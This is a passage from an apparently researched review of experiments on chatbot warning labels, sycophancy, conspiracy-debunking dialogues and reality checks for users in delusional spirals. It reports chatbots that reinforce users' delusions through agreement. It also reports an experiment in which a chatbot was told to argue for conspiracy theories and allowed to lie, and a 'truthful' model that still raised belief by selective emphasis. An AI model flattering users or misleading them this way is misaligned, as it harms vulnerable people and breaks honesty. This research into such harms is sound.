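In the second study, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The general warning reduced persuasion by 3.23 points, although the interval just included zero. In another group, which read the same warning plus an intent disclosure saying which answer the chatbot would argue for, the reduction was 3.50 points, not significantly different. This suggests that people may not need to know the chatbot's exact goal to resist it, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from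 the extra information.

Orchinik and Rand combined the two studies in two ways. Warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%) in one calculation and by 2.06 points (interval 0.73 to 3.40) in the other. People in the control groups moved by an average of 8.42 points, so a 2.06-point reduction is only about a quarter of that. The results differ because the calculations give different weights to topics on which the chatbot moved people a lot and topics on which it moved them a little. It is fair to say that warnings cut persuasion by about half in proportional terms and reduced the average person's attitude change by about two points.

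The 48% figure may understate how much of the persuasion the warnings removed. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the apparent persuasion in the control group may be this ordinary drift. The drift affects warned and unwarned people alike, so comparing them is still fair, but it would make the total persuasion look larger than it was and the share removed by the warnings look smaller.

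Ibrahim and colleagues' behaviour warnings produced a different pattern. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot, made it seem less objective and made people less likely to say they would use it again, though these effects were small (d between 0.11 and 0.18). Neither version changed how much people felt the chatbot understood, validated and cared about them.

No banner had a statistically significant effect on answers to the questions about the conflict itself. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat such a result as evidence against a meaningful benefit only if the most favourable end of the 95% interval was below a d of 0.15. The table applies their rule. Positive numbers mean that people became less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

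| Banner | Outcome | Effect (d) and 95% interval | Rules out a benefit of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-identity label | Less sure of being right | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | Borderline |
| Behaviour warning | Less sure of being right | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | No |
| Behaviour warning plus harms | Less sure of being right | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | No |
| AI-identity label | More willing to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | Yes |
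| Behaviour warning | More willing to repair | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | No |
| Behaviour warning plus harms | More willing to repair | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) | Yes |

Only one of the four results for behaviour warnings meets the rule. The other three are compatible with improvements of up to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. With roughly 650 people in each group, an estimate has to be about 0.04 or lower to rule out a benefit of 0.15, so even a warning with no effect would sometimes fail to meet the rule by chance. The trial provides no reliable evidence that the warnings helped, but the paper's conclusion that they "do not reduce users' susceptibility" is too strong.

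The warnings' effects on perception and influence also differ less than the paper's title suggests. Both warnings significantly reduced perceived objectivity, by 0.11. They also reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09, but this was not statistically significant. These reductions are close enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

Consistent with their own conclusion, Ibrahim and colleagues cite a related experiment, Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), as evidence that warning labels do not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Because Orchinik and Rand's warning succeeded on political topics, this result suggests that the chatbot's agreement with the user may matter more than the topic.

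### How far apart the results are

The findings "cut persuasion by half" and "had no reliable effect" are based on similar estimates, reported in different units. Orchinik and Rand report points, while Ibrahim and colleagues report standard deviations. If attitudes in the American studies varied as much as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, where the standard deviation after the chat was 27 points, a reduction of 2.06 points is a d of about 0.08 (interval roughly 0.03 to 0.13). Ibrahim and colleagues' behaviour warning had the same estimated effect on people's sense of being right.

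Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect partly because they asked about attitudes before and after the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards, so differences between people's conflicts added noise. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, people's starting attitudes explained about half the variance in their final attitudes, so adjusting for them makes the intervals almost 30% narrower.

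Proportions are also hard to compare. The intent disclosure and the general warning each removed about half of the chatbot's influence, although the British chatbot had moved people further. Perhaps a good warning halves a chatbot's influence, whatever its size. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial cannot test this because it had no group with a neutral chatbot, so how far the sycophantic one moved people is unknown. An effect of 0.08 could be half of its influence or a small fraction of it. Cheng and colleagues found a considerable effect with a similar chatbot, but they compared it with one that disapproved of the user.

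### Why warnings might work better against argument than agreement

The trials may still reflect a real difference, which several features could explain. None of these explanations has been tested directly, because each team varied only the notices and, in one study, the style of argument.

The most obvious difference is that the political chatbots tried to persuade people, usually against their existing views. Once users recognise this, persuasion knowledge gives them a reason to push back. A chatbot that agrees with the user does not seem to be persuading anyone, and it gives the user no unwelcome claim to resist. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research finding that human flattery continues to influence people after they recognise it as insincere.

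Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data could offer a partial check. They assigned policies at random, so some people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy they already supported. They report that the effect of the intent disclosure did not detectably differ between supporters and opponents, but the tests they report for this cover anger and counterarguing, not attitude change. The data are public, so other researchers could run the same comparison for attitude change. They would have to account for strong supporters having little room to move further up the scale.

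Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement may also influence people through feelings. Their warnings did not reduce users' sense of being understood and cared for, which may have been how the chatbot affected them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot relied instead on information, and software identified about two checkable factual claims in each of its messages. A warning about selective evidence gives users an obvious way to discount such claims, but it is less clear how they would discount sympathy. This explanation may apply only to personal matters, because earlier research by Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, not validation, made political attitudes more extreme.

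The topic may matter. Participants in the British trial rated the importance of their assigned policy at only about 43 out of 100, and admitting to having wronged a friend is probably more uncomfortable than changing one's stated opinion on tax policy. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they could easily accept a warning about flattery in general but ignore it in their own case. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that their warnings were too generic for people to see the risk as personal. But Orchinik and Rand's generic warning worked about as well as the version that named the chatbot's goal.

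The warnings also differed in format. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the warning before chatting. In the British trial, people had to keep the card open for ten seconds, and banners then repeated the message. Ibrahim and colleagues used only a banner, which is easy to ignore while typing about a painful argument. Some participants must have read it, since trust fell, but they may not have kept it in mind. Prominence alone does not make a notice work, because the British AI-identity label was as prominent as the intent disclosure.

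### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these possibilities together by varying them independently in one trial. Each participant would state a view they already hold, rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns and rate it again. The researchers would randomise four things:

- whether the chatbot agrees with the view or disputes it
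- whether the view concerns a policy or the participant's own conduct in a real conflict
- whether the notice appears on a card before the chat or only in a banner
- whether the notice warns that the chatbot may give a one-sided picture or contains neutral text of the same length

This gives 16 combinations. The warning's wording is true of both chatbots, so it would stay the same while the other conditions varied. The main outcome would be how far people moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing them.

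| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The warning weakens the disputing chatbot but not the agreeing one, on both topics | People resist influence when they notice an attempt to change their mind |
| The warning works for policies but not personal conflicts, with both chatbots | Judgements about oneself are harder to protect |
| The warning works on a card but not in a banner | People need to read and absorb the warning first |
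| The warning works about equally well throughout | The existing trials differ mainly in precision |

Another group should talk to a neutral chatbot, to measure how much influence there was to remove. Ibrahim and colleagues have already built suitable chatbots for their separate studies of sycophancy and relationships. They gave agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and style, so they differed only in how they treated the user's views.

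The trial would need about 5,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations in the warning's effect between the agreeing and disputing chatbots. Adjusting for the initial ratings would reduce that to about 2,800 if they explain half the variance. With the same adjustment, detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would require nearly 10,000 people. Researchers could reduce these numbers by choosing topics on which chatbots have a strong influence, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

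Even this experiment would differ from a delusional spiral in two important ways. First, it would not involve a factually false belief. The existing trials used political attitudes and judgements about personal conflicts, on which reasonable people can disagree, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories. Second, users would see the warning from the beginning, as they did in all three trials, and could discount every reply as it arrived. Somebody who first sees a warning after three weeks has already accepted hundreds of replies. Testing a late warning would require showing it to some participants only after the chatbot had changed their minds, and then following them for more than a few minutes.

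### Warnings that make people reject good answers

None of the three trials measured whether warnings help users tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones or only make them more distrustful, because none compared how warned users responded to the two kinds of claim. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in overall trust in generative AI, which is encouraging, but users who still trust AI in general can dismiss a correct reply.

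Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both kinds of error. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students, most of them aged 18, to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer lesson on how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. The lesson took about four minutes to read. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a recommended solution from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were plausible but wrong.

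Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% in the control group. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance. Those who had read the lesson also rejected 36.8% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

Students in the control group accepted 80.9% of the right answers and 55.9% of the wrong ones, a discernment of 25 percentage points. Students who had read the lesson accepted 63.2% and 48.7%, a discernment of only 14.5 points. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling good answers from bad, although a study of 36 people is too small to measure the change with any precision.

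One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. They cite Puppart and Aru in support. The students in that study who read the lesson reported a better understanding of how ChatGPT works, but they accepted its recommendations less often overall. The study therefore does not support the claim about greater reliance.

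Research on other AI systems is mixed. Puppart and Aru list earlier experiments in which a short text or a reminder to verify AI advice reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. But the German research centre TRR 318 describes an image-classification study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*. Participants received AI advice that got worse during the experiment, and urging them to be sceptical tended to reduce their performance. Practice may help more than general calls for scepticism. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI-literacy programme improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

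Unlike a maths student, who can check a recommendation by working through the puzzle, a user who thinks they have discovered a new law of physics often cannot check the chatbot's reasoning, which is why they relied on it. Being generally suspicious of the chatbot does not help them recognise the one reply that correctly points out the mistake, especially if it is the only reply they did not want to hear.

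### Whether reminders can harm attached users

AI-identity labels appear to have little effect on what people believe. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders can also harm some users. New York requires such reminders for every user of an AI companion, and California requires them for minors. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains the argument.

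People who become attached to chatbots already know that the chatbots are not human. If that knowledge did not prevent the attachment, reminding them may not weaken it. The knowledge can also encourage attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe that software, unlike a friend or colleague, won't judge them or tell others. Confiding tends to increase feelings of closeness, so a reminder that prompts more confiding could strengthen the attachment.

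Their other concern is that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a chatbot but are also sad that it is not a person, which researchers call the bittersweet paradox. Reminding users that the chatbot is not a person while they are describing their loneliness may make them feel lonelier. At worst, the researchers fear, emphasising that the chatbot does not exist in this reality could encourage a suicidal user to try to join it. They cite a young person's final message, which expressed that wish. They do not oppose all reminders, and they expect less risk in less emotional conversations.

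*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of this argument. It studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, through interviews, focus groups and a four-week diary that eight of them completed. One participant felt "no shame or judgment" with the chatbot but could not help feeling judged by people. Another wished they had a person to talk to and found it sad that a bot was their main outlet. Many had started using chatbots for work or study and drifted into personal conversations, and recognising the risks rarely led them to stop. Several had lost access to therapy or could not afford it, and a notice about the chatbot did not provide the alternative they lacked.

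*An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* examined user reviews and found that reviewers also valued having somewhere to talk without judgement and without burdening friends or family. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes a survey that linked attachment to dependence. Among 123 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, those who rated their relationship with it more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited them from social media groups for companion chatbots, where the most committed users are likely to gather.

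None of this evidence compares attached users who receive reminders with similar users who do not. The interviews and reviews show that people can know a chatbot is software and still grow close to it, but not that being reminded makes anyone closer. The surveys measured attachment and dependence without any reminders, and they cannot show which of the two came first.

The argument also does not fully address Alex Bores's case for New York's law, which is that a reminder can interrupt people who know a chatbot is software but start treating it as human. People can forget something they know when it matters, so evidence about what users know cannot settle the dispute.

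The evidence for the suicide concern is weaker still. In Higley's interview, Campos-Castillo discusses two teenagers who died after regularly talking with chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community about moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether the community led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental-health problems explained both. The cases are a good reason to monitor reminders for harm, but we cannot tell from them whether a reminder contributed to either death.

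The label trials are the closest randomised evidence, and they show neither the benefit nor the harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI-identity label left people's warmth towards the chatbot almost unchanged (1.35 points higher on a 100-point scale, 90% interval −0.96 to 3.65). Ibrahim and colleagues' label did not detectably affect how understood people felt or whether they expected to return. But participants had used the chatbot for only a few minutes, so they had no relationship with it that a reminder could strengthen or damage. Neither team measured loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

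A direct test would recruit people who already use a companion chatbot most days, randomly vary the reminders they see, and track their attachment, loneliness and distress for several weeks. Such a trial is feasible, because *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes one that assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. New York law requires companies to show the notice at a minimum frequency, so a company there could not withhold it from a control group. It could still compare that minimum with more frequent reminders, or hold back the extra reminders when a conversation becomes emotional, as Laestadius proposes. Because the feared harm includes suicide, the researchers would need clinicians on hand and a rule for stopping the trial early.

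## Experiments in which the chatbot argues back

Unlike a warning, a reality-check prompt questions the belief itself. The best evidence that this can work comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation of about eight minutes lowered such beliefs by roughly a fifth, and that the drop remained two months later.

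### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, along with their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the description in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it at 50 or above. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that was given their reasons and rating and instructed to talk them out of the theory. The others chatted with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

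In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. After the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months and found no significant change since the end of the chat. The effect was still 12.7 points if they assumed that the 14% who did not reply had returned to their original belief.

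Those figures come from the original paper, which has since needed correcting. The researchers told the journal *Science* that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* alerted readers while *Science* evaluated the corrected results. The corrected data archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, slightly fewer in total than before. It still shows a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The exact size of the drop may change slightly,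 but the finding looks secure.

Some evidence also suggests that the conversations did more than spread general doubt. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the chatbot as true and one as misleading. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Belief did not fall significantly in these cases, and the change differed significantly from the change for false theories. Because there were so few such cases, this is only weak evidence that the conversations helped participants tell true conspiracies from false ones.

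### Evidence did most of the work

A chatbot that argues with people for eight minutes also responds to what they say, keeps a calm tone and writes fluently, and any of these might have changed their minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,193 people by removing the possible causes one at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
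|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Full conversation with evidence | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Full conversation with evidence | 14.6 |
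| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing evidence made a clear difference. The chatbot without evidence still told people that their theory was false. It acknowledged the feelings behind the belief, told stories, drew analogies and usually asked people to think of those affected by the events, such as 9/11 first responders. This lowered belief by 3.8 points, and in the second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who never discussed their theory.

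The comparison matters for companies' safety messages because a reply that recognises the user's fear and then says the belief is untrue is much like the version that barely worked. OpenAI's sample reply about hostile aircraft is better because it offers another explanation, but it does not address whatever the user saw or heard that made aircraft seem threatening. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared the two approaches directly among 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations tailored to each person's claim lowered confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong.

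Tone, length and dialogue may still contribute something. The first *Just the Facts* experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. In the second, a single message produced an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade halved its influence when it argued for a policy. Halving the effect here would have meant a loss of about 5.5 points. The estimated loss was 1.8 points, with a range extending to 6.1, so a halving is unlikely but possible. People may discount a known persuader less when the dispute is about checkable facts. If so, companies could be open about the purpose of a reality check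 without making it much less effective.

The effect does not depend on the speaker being a machine either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief fell by about the same amount in both groups. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The title of a study of health-related beliefs by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) goes further, crediting chatbots with reducing such beliefs "despite being perceived as AI". A well-informed friend could in principle do the same job, though few friends know facts as varied as the melting point of steel and the layout of Parkland Hospital.

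Percentage points are a better guide to the results of this research than standardised effects. Costello and colleagues originally reported d values of 1.15 and 0.79 for their two experiments, far above the usual threshold for a medium effect. But they included only people who rated their belief in their theory at 50 or higher, so the starting scores were bunched together, and dividing by a small spread gives a large d. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the 10.9-point drop gives a d of 0.70 when divided by the spread before the conversation and 0.44 when divided by the spread afterwards. The average participant began the second experiment about 80% sure and finished about 66% sure, a real drop that still left them believing the theory.

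### Strongly held beliefs and beliefs with no ready rebuttal

People in a delusional spiral have usually built much of their life around the belief, so the results for committed believers matter more than the averages. In Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, belief fell 5.8 points relative to the control group among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the drop was 9.8 points for theories that people rated very important and 14.7 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Belief also fell 7.3 points relative to the control group among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the theory, and an estimated 10.7 points among people with low trust in AI.

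The effect extends to beliefs tied to identity. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced the belief compared with two control conditions, and improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had begun with unfavourable ones. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, the strongest election deniers changed their beliefs the most, although they also had the most room to change.

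All these theories are well known, and critics have spent years rebutting them. A chatbot trained on that material can draw on rebuttals to almost any argument. It has no such material on a belief that a user worked out alone last week. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) comes closest to testing that situation because its experiments ran just after major events, when little corrective evidence existed. An earlier version of the paper describes the first experiment, with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Those who held conspiratorial views about the attempt had a five-turn conversation with a language model. The conversations still reduced belief. Participants who had one were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second attempt on Trump's life, though the evidence for such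 spillover is weaker. After the killing of Charlie Kirk, when facts about the gunman and his motives emerged quickly, the model relied heavily on those facts.

Boissin and colleagues also tested beliefs that involved no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief in these fell by 5 points, compared with 10 points for conspiracy theories. The experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so about a point of each drop may be the ordinary drift seen in other experiments' control groups. A private theory of physics is more like a pseudoscientific claim than a conspiracy theory about 9/11, which is a reason to expect the smaller drop.

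Nobody in these experiments believed that strangers were following them or that a chatbot had chosen them for a mission. A chatbot can explain how contrails form, but it can't check who was parked outside a user's house on Tuesday.

### A chatbot that questions beliefs about a breakup

The chatbot *overit*, made for people getting over a breakup, targets users' beliefs about their own lives. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain to either one session with the chatbot, usually about 20 minutes long, or questionnaires alone.

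The conversation had four stages. The chatbot first asked what had happened and looked for conclusions such as "I'm not good enough". It then chose at least one such belief and went through the evidence for and against it with the user. Next, it raised "what if" questions and other explanations for events that the user had taken as reflecting badly on themselves. Finally, it asked what had changed in the user's thinking. The method is cognitive reappraisal, in which people state a distressing interpretation, weigh the evidence for it and look for one that fits better.

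Menzel and colleagues argue that a model told both to validate a user and to challenge distorted beliefs tends to fall back on validation, which is a problem for any reality check that relies on adding an anti-sycophancy instruction to the chatbot's prompt. They therefore used two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every turn. The first wrote the reply, using only the instructions for the current stage. The second checked the last three exchanges for whether the user had named a core belief, whether the chatbot had challenged it and whether the user had seriously considered an alternative. The conversation could not move past the second stage until this check found that the user had named a core belief.

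After seven days, distress had fallen by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the questionnaire group (95% interval 3.0 to 7.7). Among people who completed both surveys, it fell by an average of 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the questionnaire group (d = 0.70). After about a month, the advantage had shrunk to 2.9 points (0.5 to 5.3) because the questionnaire group had kept recovering, not because the chatbot group had relapsed. The session may therefore have helped people recover faster without changing how much they eventually recovered.

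People who used the chatbot were 44 percentage points more likely to report a sudden insight immediately afterwards, and those who reported one improved more. One person realised they had been taking the blame for a relationship in which someone they trusted had failed them. In the statistical analysis, insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. That share is uncertain because the researchers could not control who had an insight, and people who already felt better may have been more likely to report one.

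Some participants found the chatbot's direct challenges uncomfortable, while others valued them. But on average they rated it highly for empathy and trust, so a chatbot can challenge people on a painful belief without most of them coming to dislike it.

The trial does not show that the challenge itself helped. People in the comparison group talked to no one, and a sympathetic chatbot that challenged nothing might have done as well. The chatbot group also saw a personal "recovery score", which the others did not, and a third of participants had dropped out by the seventh day. Above all, the researchers measured distress, not how firmly people held the belief being challenged. The average breakup was almost 18 months old, and most participants presumably wanted to feel differently about it, whereas someone who believes they have made a great discovery usually does not want to stop believing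 it.

### How therapists question a delusion

Some people whose harmful beliefs are escalating are ill or close to becoming ill, and for them clinical evidence is a better guide than surveys of volunteers. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed reports of AI-associated delusions in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots may reinforce delusional thinking*, the review found no clear evidence that chatbots can cause psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability, but chatbots may strengthen delusions or speed up their development in people already at risk. The review divides delusions into grandiose, romantic and paranoid types, and agreement from a chatbot can reinforce all three.

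Different types of delusion call for different challenges. A grandiose claim about mathematics may contain a step that the user can check. A romantic delusion about a spirit speaking through the software makes the chatbot part of the belief, and a paranoid delusion can easily expand to include a chatbot that starts to object.

Clinicians are generally wary of telling patients flatly that a delusion is false. A person who believes in a plot can assume that anyone who denies it has been fooled or is part of it. The patient may then stop confiding in the clinician or stop coming, and the clinician loses the chance to help with anything else, including sleep, medication and safety. Agreeing with the delusion to avoid conflict is no better, because it reinforces the belief.

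Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis tries to avoid both mistakes. The therapist first asks how the belief arose, what it explains and how it harms the patient, and takes the distress seriously without endorsing the explanation. The therapist and patient then look for other explanations of the same experiences and, when the patient is willing, design a test. For example, a man who believes that the cars on his street are following him might agree to write down number plates for a week. Before he starts, he and the therapist write down what each explanation predicts. The same plates should turn up wherever he goes if the cars are following him, but not if they belong to neighbours and passing traffic. He collects the evidence himself, so he can accept the result without relying on the therapist's word.

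Meta-analyses have generally found that the therapy, delivered by trained therapists over many sessions, produces small to medium average reductions in delusions compared with usual care, and has less of an advantage over other talking therapies. The d of 1.15 from the conspiracy experiments doesn't show that a chatbot does better in eight minutes, because the two sets of studies differ in their participants, the beliefs they target, their comparison groups and the spread of their scores.

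A chatbot could use the joint test. A user who claims to have broken a widely used encryption scheme could try to decrypt a message that someone else has encrypted, after agreeing what failure would mean. The result would not depend on the chatbot's word, but a sycophantic chatbot that helps design or interpret the test can present a failure as a partial success. Some tests would also be dangerous, such as following a suspected pursuer or stopping medication to see what happens.

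### From paid volunteers to someone in a spiral

The conspiracy experiments seem to conflict with the clinical warning against confrontation. *Just the Facts* found no detectable harm from presenting the conversation as a debate or announcing that the AI intended to persuade. One explanation is that the warning and the experiments involve different people. Most believers in conspiracy theories are not delusional, and a belief about the moon landings rarely makes them lose sleep or a job.

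Their certainty may be different too. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell at every starting level, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. The average participant in the second experiment moved from 80.5% to 65.9%. Evidence that would produce that change in an ideal reasoner would take one who started at 99% only to about 98%, but the most convinced volunteers moved much further. A survey rating of 100 therefore seems to mean a firm belief that is still open to doubt, whereas clinicians use the word "delusion" for beliefs that are not.

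Participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to keep listening. Even so, in the second experiment 5.1% of the people in the full argument left before giving a final rating, compared with 2.4% of those who chatted about something else and 0.8% of those who received one message. Users at home can close the window, ask for another answer or open a different app, and those who most need a reality check may be the first to leave.

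The two-month follow-up is impressive, but it measured persistence in ordinary life, where participants were not returning each evening to a chatbot that had helped them develop the theory. The chatbot in the experiment was also instructed to argue against the theory in every round, whereas the chatbots in Luthra's tests soon went back to affirming the delusion. For a reality check to interrupt a spiral, the chatbot would have to keep disagreeing after the user had made clear that disagreement was unwelcome.

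The evidence gives good reason to expect that a specific, well-supported challenge will help some people early in a spiral, when the belief is a factual claim about public matters and they are still asking whether it is true. There is much less reason to expect a challenge to help someone who has held a private belief for weeks, is sleeping badly and sees doubters as enemies. It might have no effect on that person or might lead them to end the conversation, and no experiment has measured how often either happens.

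A challenge may affect behaviour even when it doesn't change a belief. In the last of four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a theory they were unsure of, before and after talking to a chatbot. After the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. On average, willingness to spread the theory fell even among people whose private belief had not fallen. The result suggests that doubt can make people cautious before they change their minds, though posting is a mild act compared with confronting a supposed persecutor.

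### Taking down a belief the chatbot helped to build

The same four experiments, with 3,996 participants, provide the closest test of whether an AI can reverse a belief that it has strengthened. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue that the theory was true and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points, about as much as it fell when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the second, ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points.

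The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second instance of the model rebutted the first instance's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left people less convinced than at the start. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after the chatbot argued for it, and 10% sure after the correction.

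This correction was so powerful because an honest retraction removes the support that a belief already has, which a new counterargument cannot do. In the earlier simulations, the naive user, an ideal reasoner, had odds of 130 to 1 on the false belief after 12 confirmations. If she learned that the bot had made up all 12 replies, they would no longer count as evidence, and her odds would return to 1 to 1. Any real evidence against the belief would then take her below her starting point, and the participants also ended up below theirs.

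In real use, a retraction would be harder to believe. Costello and colleagues could truthfully say they had instructed the chatbot to deceive people, which gave participants a simple reason to discard everything it had told them. A company would have to say its chatbot agreed with the user because it tends to agree with people. The user can accept that in general and still think the chatbot was right about their own discovery. Someone who believes a conscious being has awakened in the software could take the correction as a sign that the company has silenced that being.

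The participants also started out uncertain, spent only minutes with the misleading chatbot, and were corrected immediately. Everyone it misled received the correction, so there was no comparison group to show how far belief would have fallen without it, or with the admission alone. Some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that this is rarely a serious problem in online experiments.

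In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory. It did so partly by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much like the truthful but selective bot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. A chatbot that misled someone this way would have fewer false statements to retract, so to correct the belief it would have to supply the context it left out.

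A chatbot's objections may also fail because users don't find it credible. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had received a strong message about a chatbot's political bias were less likely to find it persuasive when it tried to correct a misconception (d = −0.31). They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). Admitting to sycophancy might have a similar effect. The admission would give users reason to doubt both the chatbot's earlier endorsements and its current objections, but a user who wants to keep the belief could discount only the objections.

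A correction is therefore more likely to work if it does not rest on the chatbot's authority. The chatbot could say plainly which of its earlier statements were wrong, show the error in a form the user can check, and point to someone outside the conversation. Anthropic's instructions to Claude discourage even the first of these. Users can also seek an independent opinion themselves, as Allan Brooks eventually did when he asked a second chatbot about his theory.

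## Tests of safer chatbot behaviour on simulated users

The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories argued because researchers had instructed them to. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, so a company needs to know whether its chatbot will detect a delusional spiral and stop reinforcing it. Leading volunteers into psychosis to find out would be unethical, so researchers have a script or a language model play the person at risk. This method also suits teams outside the companies. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes MIT researchers who had no privileged access to company data and simulated cases instead.

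Models differ greatly in how often they confirm a simulated user's delusions, and the right instructions can make the models that do it more often do it less. But because the users are simulated, these tests measure only what the chatbot says, not whether it changes a person's beliefs.

### How a test works

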